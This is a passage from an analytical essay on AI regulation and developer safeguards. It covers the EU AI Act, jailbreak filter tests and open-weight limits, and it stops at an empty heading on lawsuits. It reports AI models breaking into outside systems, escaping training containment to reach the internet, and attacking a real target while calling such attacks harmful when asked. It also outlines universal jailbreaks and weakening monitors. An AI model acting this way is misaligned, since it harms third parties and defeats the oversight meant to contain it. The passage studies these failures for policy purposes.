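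Supporters of an override want to spare developers from having to follow different rules in dozens of states. The state laws do differ, but so far only slightly. For example, a company that can meet New York's deadline for reporting an incident can also meet California's.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum, even though states have often acted on technology while Congress stalled. The public seems to agree, since stopping states from regulating AI was the least popular proposal in the June poll.

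An override might still be worth accepting in return for a federal power to block dangerous releases, which would be stronger than anything in the three state laws. It would not be worth accepting for a federal law that only copied them, especially if Congress then failed to update it. An expiry date, like the three years in the June draft, would limit the damage if that happened.

### Approval first or correction afterwards

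In many countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a developer notifies the Commission and carries on unless the Commission intervenes. From what Reuters reported, the Senate draft also seems to allow release unless the government objects.

The difference between requiring a regulator's approval before release and allowing release unless the regulator objects matters most when the regulator is slow or overworked. A backlog keeps safe models off the market if they need prior approval, but lets dangerous ones through if the regulator has to object to stop them.

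A rough calculation shows when prior approval would be worth its cost. Suppose that waiting for approval costs society $200 million in lost benefits per model, that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and that approval would prevent half of the catastrophes that later correction would not. Approval then pays for itself if a model has more than a 0.4% chance of causing such a catastrophe:

**$200 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.4%**

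If the regulator would prevent only one catastrophe in ten, the figure rises to 2%. All these inputs are invented, and nobody can measure the risk of a single model this precisely. But the calculation suggests that prior approval makes sense only for models with a real chance of doing enormous and irreversible harm, and only if the regulator is good at spotting them. The best candidates are probably open-weight releases of the most capable models, because mistakes can't be corrected afterwards. The case is much weaker for a chatbot that runs on its maker's computers, since the company can switch it off.

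### Detailed rules or a duty to manage risk

A law can require specific actions, or it can require companies to keep risks low and let them choose how. The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission is a specific requirement, so anyone can check whether a company met it, but a company can meet it without making anything safer. The broader duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks covers dangers that nobody foresaw when the EU wrote the law, but a company with good lawyers can dispute what it requires.

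The Code of Practice is a reasonable compromise between the two. It is more specific than the Act but still lets a company use a better method if it has one. The compromise depends on the Commission being willing to reject bad alternatives. There is little evidence so far that it will, because full enforcement began only in August 2026, and for the first year the Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

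### Model, company or use

The AI Act's stricter duties depend on the model, while the FRONTIER Act would cover companies based on their research spending. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says this would limit it to the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Spending is easy to check, and a rule based on it does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient. But a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model might fall outside the law.

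Rules for companies can also address dangers that don't come from any single product, such as careless testing or model parameters that are easy to steal. A regulator that looked only at finished models could miss both.

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, argue that regulators should focus on how AI is used, because nobody can guarantee how a modern AI system will behave. They draw on DBOT, an AI system they built to value shares the way their colleague Aswath Damodaran does. Damodaran reaches the same value when given the same information twice, but DBOT's answers vary. About two thirds of its valuations fall within 7% of its average, or between $93 and $107 for a share it values at $100 on average. Dhar and Sedoc say they would trust DBOT much less if that range were 30%.

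How much variation in a model's answers is tolerable depends on the task. Someone designing a house may welcome different suggestions, but a patient in a mental health crisis should not get different advice from one hour to the next. Dhar and Sedoc therefore want rules for each use. For example, AI companions would have to check users' ages and detect those at risk, while financial tools would have to disclose expected variation. They base this approach on finance, where fines in the 1990s and later laws led firms to set up compliance departments.

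They are right that the danger of a system often depends on its setting, and no test of a general-purpose model can cover every clinic and bank that might adopt it. But variation is an incomplete measure of safety, because a system that gave the same terrible advice every time would have no variation. Averages also hide rare failures, such as the break-ins during Anthropic's tests.

The bigger problem is that some harm comes before any member of the public uses a model. No customer was using the experimental OpenAI models when they attacked Hugging Face. A thief who stole a model's parameters could also do damage without using a regulated product. Dhar and Sedoc could answer that testing is also a use, but then their rules would have to govern how developers train and contain models, which is the kind of regulation they wanted to avoid. A sensible system would have rules both for particular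 uses and for the companies that build the most capable models.

### Objections to a strong regulator

Critics worry that AI companies would capture their regulator, so that it served them instead of the public. The companies might win weak rules, or rules so expensive that smaller rivals couldn't follow them. Limiting the heaviest duties to the largest developers helps protect smaller rivals, but it doesn't prevent weak rules. To guard against those, outsiders need to see what the regulator is doing, so the secrecy of the American scheme is a problem. Capture would do more harm under a system of prior approval, because a company that captured the licensing office could keep competitors off the market altogether.

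A regulator may also know too little to use its powers well. Before the Commission's powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the news service Agence Europe. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no power to stop a model, has more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and on 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission. But most of its members work in academia and presumably have other jobs to do, so the panel is a good source of warnings but can't replace full-time staff who can spend weeks examining a company's systems.

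Delaying a model's release also delays its benefits. During a three-month wait, for example, the model can't help anyone find a drug or fix a security flaw. This is a fair objection to requiring prior approval for every model, but the AI Act requires no such wait, and 30 days for a few models is modest. Governments can also limit this loss by giving some users early access. Under the American order, companies that run critical infrastructure get a new model before the public does, so they can use it to find and repair their own weaknesses first.

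The hardest objection to answer is that strict rules help competitors abroad. The AI Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, so American and Chinese developers who sell in Europe face the same duties as European ones, and a company can't escape them by moving its headquarters. But a developer can withhold its best model from Europe, and Europeans would then lose its benefits while remaining exposed to people elsewhere who misuse it. A foreign company that posts an open-weight model online, with no staff or revenue in Europe, is even harder to regulate. The Commission could order the company to withdraw the model and fine it €15 million, but would have trouble collecting the money.

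## Technical limits on what a released model will do

Developers can make a model harder to misuse without waiting for a regulator. Much of this effort goes into preventing biological weapons and cyberattacks, because one person with the right help might do enormous damage. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus, the model may lack the information, or its developer may have trained it to refuse. If it starts to answer, a separate filter may cut it off. The company may also require proof of identity before the model helps with such subjects, or withhold its most capable model from the general public.

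### Leaving knowledge out and training refusals in

Removing hazardous training data can hold up well against later retraining, but it probably suits biology better than hacking. Papers on how to alter dangerous viruses are a small and fairly distinct part of the scientific literature. Attacking software takes mostly the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, so removing that knowledge would ruin the model's programming ability. Even in biology, a user can supply the missing information by pasting a paper into the prompt.

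Training a model to refuse harmful requests adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. This stops people who simply ask, but it does much less against people who try to trick the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated test in which a Claude model without any filters refused only 14% of the requests designed to get past its safeguards.

### Filters around the model

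Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, responded to that 14% by putting two more AI models, called classifiers, around the main one. They first listed, in ordinary English, what users may and may not ask about. For chemical weapons, the list allows questions about high-school chemistry but not about purifying restricted chemicals. An AI model then used the list to write large numbers of example requests and answers, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known kinds of trick. The classifiers learned from these examples. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence. If a new threat appears, the company changes the list and retrains the classifiers.

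The researchers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Someone building a weapon needs many answers. If a filter missed 5% of dangerous requests at random, someone who needed five answers and had one try at each would get all five about three times in ten million. That calculation doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, because a trick that works on one question also works on most of the others.

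Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get past a classifier guarding its model, and offered up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, although some testers did extract harmful information. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept displaying text after the classifier had flagged it.

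This first version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then trained a lighter version, which refused over 95% of the attacks in the automated test. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the first version, so they should not be quoted with the 0.38-point increase as if both described the same system.

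A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented Anthropic's replacement. A check that uses very little compute runs on every conversation, examining the main model's internal calculations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more compute-intensive classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together. The first check can be oversensitive because it never blocks a conversation by itself.

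| | Older design | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the filters | 100% | 3.5% |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.05% |
| Attempts by human testers | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious weaknesses found | 13 | 1 |

The fall in cost is the most impressive result. If the old filters added about 24% to the cost of running a model, filters that cost 3.5% as much would add less than 1%. The fall in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

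The new filters may also be harder to beat, but this is less certain. At the earlier test's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious weaknesses on average. Even at that rate, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The two tests also used different Claude models.

No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for the 2026 design in roughly 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's filters are very good at stopping the people Anthropic hired to test them, but that does not mean they stop everyone.

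### Why most blocked requests are harmless

A filter can be accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it blocks something, because dangerous requests are so rare. Take ten million requests, of which 1 in 100,000 is dangerous. That makes 100 dangerous requests. A filter that catches 95% of them stops 95 and misses five. If it also wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, it turns away about 50,000 harmless requests:

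**50,000 ÷ 95 ≈ 526 harmless requests blocked for each dangerous one caught**

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the danger is rare. A company that reported every blocked user to the police would mostly be reporting students and scientists. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% barely changes the ratio, which falls to 505, though it does cut the number of missed requests from five to one. Lowering wrongful blocks from 0.5% to 0.05% brings the ratio down to about 53. (Anthropic's 0.05% counts all refusals, including the correct ones, so its rate of wrongful blocks should be slightly lower still.)

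The fifty thousand refusals in ten million fall mostly on biologists, chemists and security researchers, which makes them a bigger problem than if they fell evenly on everyone. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which Claude models were asked to screen 844 biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxin sequences but only 7% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused none of the toxin sequences.

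Opus was nearly as strict as Sonnet about toxins and refused less than a fifth as many harmless sequences, so some of the refusals that hinder scientists are avoidable. But even Opus's 7% refusal rate is more than a hundred times the 0.05% that Anthropic measured across ordinary traffic. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but the average for all users is still a poor guide for a biologist deciding whether to rely on a model.

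### Identity checks and vetted users

Hacking requests are harder to filter than biology requests because a security engineer looking for a flaw in a company's software may type exactly what a criminal would type. The best remaining clue is then who is asking.

A developer can ask for identity documents or proof of employment before it unlocks this kind of help. It can then relax the filters for a hospital's security team without relaxing them for everybody. These checks also make repeated attacks harder to hide. Anthropic's testers needed about 198,000 attempts to find one serious weakness in the latest filters, and someone who made thousands of attempts under a real name would be easy to notice and ban.

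Identity checks have obvious weaknesses. Attackers can steal or borrow an identity, or spread their attempts over many accounts, and a few people with genuine laboratory jobs may intend serious harm. The checks also require honest users to give up some privacy, and they exclude competent people without an institutional affiliation. There seems to be little published evidence on how many attackers they deter, so claims about their value rest mostly on reasoning of this kind.

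The strictest limit is to release a model only to users the developer has chosen. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States given access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

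Limited release avoids the base-rate problem, because a company can examine a few hundred organisations far more carefully than ten million requests. Limited release can also give defenders a head start in repairing their systems. However, it lets a private company decide who gets protected first. Hospitals and water companies in most countries run much the same software as American ones, but their governments had to wait for access. Limited release also does not help if a model does harm during the developer's own tests, which is a problem of containment.

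### How long safeguards last under attack

Developers' tests of their own products need checking, and the AI Security Institute has done more of this than almost anyone. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that the newer one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain malicious requests. The British government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), reports that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours. It adds that the institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

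Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, credits the improvement to the money and effort that companies put into particular defences. More capable models did not become safer on their own, Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025. Attackers needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes to get its help in other harmful categories, because companies had protected what they worried about most.

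Cyber safeguards have not obviously caught up. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies's team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. A safeguard that takes experts six hours to break would stop most people who act on impulse, but it would hardly hinder a criminal gang or an intelligence service. One expert can also pass a working jailbreak to many amateurs until the company discovers and blocks it.

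An attacker also gets to choose the target. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, used the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the results:

- Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted everything, so FAR.AI could only say that a universal jailbreak would probably cost more than $14,000 to find.
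- Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for under $300.
- Grok 4.5 broke for $58 across all the fields tested, and for $24 in hacking alone.

FAR.AI had previously tested versions of the filters made by Anthropic, one of the top performers, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to attribute to favoritism. The dollar figures assume a low-skilled attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. FAR.AI found that expertise could increase the number of working jailbreaks tenfold for some models, and it does not treat a good result as proof of safety.

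These results show a weakness in multiplying effectiveness by coverage. Suppose two of four equally capable models have perfect safeguards and the other two have none. If attackers pick a model at random and give up when it refuses, the safeguards stop half of them. If attackers keep trying other models, the safeguards only delay them. FAR.AI expects a determined attacker to try several models, which seems right, although each failed attempt also gives a company a chance to spot the attacker.

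FAR.AI therefore proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. This standard is a good candidate for a legal requirement because it is technically feasible and would most improve the models that are easiest to break. It would need regular updating, and a company could train its filters to block only the known attacks, which may be why FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks.

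Some developers also have a monitor read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this oversight is becoming less reliable.

### How much harm the limits prevent

A filter that blocks every dangerous answer prevents little harm if the answers would not have helped anyone cause it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence on this. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the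 leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). The trial showed no apparent effect, but it could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

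Other results suggest that AI helped a little. More of the AI users grew cells successfully (69% against 55%), and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The AI models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and a beginner may not be able to tell.

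The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so the trial gives a rough idea of how much help a perfect filter could have taken away. If AI multiplies success by 1.4, about 30% of the AI users' successes would not have happened without it. At the top of the range the figure is 62%. At the bottom, AI made users less likely to succeed, so a filter would have prevented no successes.

The 30% figure is not a reliable estimate of the value of filters today. Hong and colleagues say their results are not an estimate of the worst case. The real task is harder than the one in their study, because their participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. But a trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so AI may help moderately skilled people more than it helps beginners.

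The models have also improved a great deal since. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical risk, which concerns known kinds of weapon. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. A company's judgements about its own products are weaker evidence than a trial, but these suggest that the modest effect seen in mid-2025 is a poor guide to late 2026.

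Biological filters are probably worth having even if their effect is still modest, because the harm they guard against could kill millions of people. The newest ones use very little computing and rarely refuse ordinary users. They refuse biologists more often, and vetted access is the obvious way to reduce those refusals.

The novices in the trial struggled partly because laboratory work takes practised manual skill. Cyberattacks don't require that skill, so the trial is no reason to worry less about hacking. An AI agent can carry out much of an attack itself, as the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests showed, so blocking its help may remove most of an unskilled attacker's capability.

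### Why the limits fail on open-weight models

Few of these measures survive once people can download a model's parameters.

| Safeguard | Model on the developer's computers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing training data | Works unless the user supplies the missing knowledge | Still works, until someone retrains the model on what is missing |
| Refusal training | Stops plain requests | Cheap retraining can remove it |
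| Filters | Check every conversation | The user can leave them off |
| Identity checks | The company can refuse or ban a user | Nobody checks |
| Vetted release | The company chooses who gets access | Impossible |

Davies said in a talk that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Better engineering can narrow that gap but probably can't close it, because refusals are stored in the parameters, which anyone who has them can change. Of the measures in the table, only removing dangerous knowledge from the training data still works after a model is downloaded, and it is least useful against hacking.

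For now the most capable models are mostly closed, which limits the damage. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap holds, a company that keeps a dangerous hacking ability behind filters and identity checks delays that ability's spread by about half a year. The delay can be very valuable, but only if defenders use it.

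Researchers can study open-weight models closely, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Most of these models are not dangerous enough for it to matter if someone removes their refusals. For the few that might be, the developer should remove the refusals and test the resulting model before release, since somebody else will remove them soon afterwards.

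## Company rules for when to stop

A developer that finds its safeguards too weak can withhold a model or stop training it. Most frontier developers have promised some version of this in their safety frameworks, and OpenAI halted some of its work twice in 2026.

A company writes such a framework by picking a test for a dangerous ability, such as hacking, setting a threshold, and saying in advance what it will do if a model reaches that threshold. Deciding early matters because stopping gets harder once the company has paid for the training and told customers when to expect the model.

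Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra was the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

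OpenAI then released Astra with stronger safeguards. The framework allowed this because even its top threshold only requires extra precautions, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are sufficient.

### The August pause

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began as a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

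OpenAI first responded by halting research runs in which its top models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then checked each run before restarting it. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's reasons were the July attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold.

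The company slowed only part of its research. Smaller training runs continued, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The problem went beyond one badly configured network. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

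OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had missed some training runs and tests in which models used tools. Detectors now examine the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI models, which investigate it. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff get an urgent alert and have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If staff can't, they should pause the run. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the runs and tests it covers, far more than the newest filters on released models add.

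### The September pause

The new procedure was soon tested in a real emergency. On 20 September, an agent in training, working on a search task with a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network's filtering and sent a question to a chatbot on the live internet. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This was presumably an urgent alert, in which case OpenAI took five times as long as its own rule allowed.

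OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, although according to its incident report it stopped the affected run first and the others later. It planned to resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking its own defences again to look for other gaps. OpenAI also abandoned the run that had escaped and planned to train a replacement from scratch.

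The September pause depended on a safety case rather than a capability threshold. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. Engineers use them in aviation and nuclear power. If an assumption proves false, the company has to stop or find a new argument.

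This seems a better trigger for containment failures. The model behind the July attack had not reached the Critical threshold, but its escape contradicted any assumption that the test environment would hold it. A safety case can still rest on an assumption that nobody thought to write down. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the company will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

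### Faster shutdowns and staged reviews

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It runs each training job inside several barriers and has its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Learning this from a deliberate attack is better than learning it from another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but the results suggest that OpenAI should expect its barriers to fail sometimes.

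For those cases, OpenAI built a central off switch, described in *Control Room*. It can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and does so automatically if the switch system itself fails. Before that, stopping a job could depend on whether the researcher's own program had a working shutdown.

The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem. In September, detecting and acknowledging it took up to 18 minutes, so the same incident could still last nearly 19 minutes, plus however long staff took to decide. OpenAI now has the monitor stop a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. That would remove the human delay if it works better than the automatic shutdown did in September.

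In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages in a model's life. The model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model enters the next stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Training in good behaviour, filters and monitoring |
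| Public release | Customers' tasks and tools | Training in good behaviour, filters and later investigation of misuse |

The company relies on containment first because it does not trust training alone to prevent harm at the research stage. Research can also involve far larger teams of agents than customers normally use. 日本時事新聞 cites the example of 10,000 agents working together on a famous math problem about fluid flow.

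### What makes a promise binding

A company can keep a vague promise to pause without changing its plans, and even a precise threshold depends on honest measurement. Suppose a company promises to pause if a model completes at least half of 40 hacking tasks. A model with a true success rate of 55% should trigger the pause, but about 21% of the time it would complete 19 or fewer tasks by chance. If the company ran the whole test three times and counted only the lowest score, the model would avoid the pause about half the time. A careful company would therefore fix the number of attempts beforehand and set the threshold somewhat below the level it considers dangerous.

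Someone must also have the authority to stop a run or a release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions. If leaders can overrule advice to delay a launch, the framework depends heavily on their character and on how closely the board watches them.

Some promises also include exceptions. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would not do this lightly and would keep its own safeguards more protective. But the clause could still let a developer relax its safeguards because a competitor was less careful.

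Companies can also rewrite the whole document, as OpenAI is doing. Revising its framework makes sense because most of it dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. The new version could be stricter or weaker, but OpenAI's recent conduct gives some reason to expect stricter rules for training.

California can fine a large developer that does not follow its published framework, which makes some voluntary promises enforceable. However, OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian and European law, so it is unclear whether the state could punish the company for breaking a promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

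### Anthropic's retreat from a promise to pause

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. It separates the steps Anthropic will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic still says it would delay development in some circumstances, mainly if it believed it was leading the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also promised regular public risk reports, such as the one METR reviewed.

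Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also thought a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without government help.

This argument has some merit, since a promise that a company expects to break is worth little, and withdrawing it openly is better than reinterpreting it later. But the new condition leaves Anthropic to judge both how dangerous its models are and how far ahead it is. A company in second place could use the same reasoning to justify continuing, however dangerous its model is.

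The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, wants Anthropic to restore the old commitment. In July, its *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators. FLI averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the results across areas.

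Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Even so, the index accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or abandoning promises to pause unilaterally. Reviewers described this as a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The grades mostly measure what companies disclose. FLI could not verify the companies' claims, and a secretive company with good internal controls would probably score badly. FLI's own policy views also affect the index, since one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

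FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack and both of OpenAI's pauses. The leading companies then supported a pause only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. OpenAI later stopped some work without waiting for its rivals, so its conduct was better than its stated position.

### When the model will not restrain itself

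Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing in August. It told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause. By then Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests, and METR later concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 is another reason for doubt. As described earlier, the model left a simulated exercise in July and submitted malicious code to a real software project. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reports that nobody was harmed. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it about this separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

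The test shows why developers need to contain a model before release, although it does not measure how Claude behaves for ordinary customers, because the model's cyber safeguards were off. A model can answer an ethics question correctly and still do the wrong thing while pursuing a task, so asking it about its values is a poor substitute for restricting what it can access.

### How far companies can regulate themselves

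A developer can act much faster than any regulator. OpenAI's monitor detected the September escape within 15 minutes, whereas New York will give companies 72 hours to report an incident. The developer also has the logs, the engineers who understand them and direct control of the computers.

But a company that has the logs may still miss what is in them or be slow to tell anyone. Another OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics in June, and TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September. Outsiders had to ask OpenAI to explain the Hugging Face attack. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, wanted "far more details". OpenAI published a technical account in late August, and METR and the research group Redwood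 Research published their own investigations.

Competition is the bigger problem. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says it lost ground to its rivals by pausing. It proposes that developers agree on thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that governments should change companies' incentives and help monitor them. This suggests that OpenAI may not expect voluntary restraint to last.

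OpenAI's pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes accept such costs, but together they lasted less than four weeks, and both came during intense public criticism. A company would find it much harder to delay for a year over a discovery that only it knew about. Companies may also struggle to slow down together, since calls for restraint from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have already helped to provoke an antitrust lawsuit. The White House seems unlikely to make them slow down. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

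A sensible law would let the company control the emergency stop but require that it work. It could require developers to rehearse a shutdown in front of an inspector, as many building owners must hold fire drills, and to tell a regulator whenever a model crosses a threshold. A rehearsal might have exposed the faulty shutdown before September. The duty to notify would make it harder for a company to quietly change a threshold after a model had crossed it.

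### Keeping a model inside the company

In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have internal models far more powerful than those they sell, and their tests have shown that these internal models are hard to contain or control. Some insiders think the companies can fix this, while others want training to stop. The report does not establish how common each view is, but these employees know things about the models that outsiders don't.

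Staff have also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic is right about this. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it and anyone from downloading a copy, but a misaligned model that OpenAI's staff use for everyday work could still do serious damage because it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. In July, FLI urged OpenAI to assess these risks before giving staff broad access, and the company's November rules now require a review at that point. Research models that had not yet reached broad staff access caused both the July attack and the September escape, so a framework that checked models only before public release would have missed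 them.

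## Liability and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Developers also write their own rules for when to report a dangerous user to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence, but decided the case did not meet its threshold for reporting to the police. Eight months later the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors and victims' families are now suing OpenAI for damages in an American court over that decision.

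### The Tumbler Ridge suits

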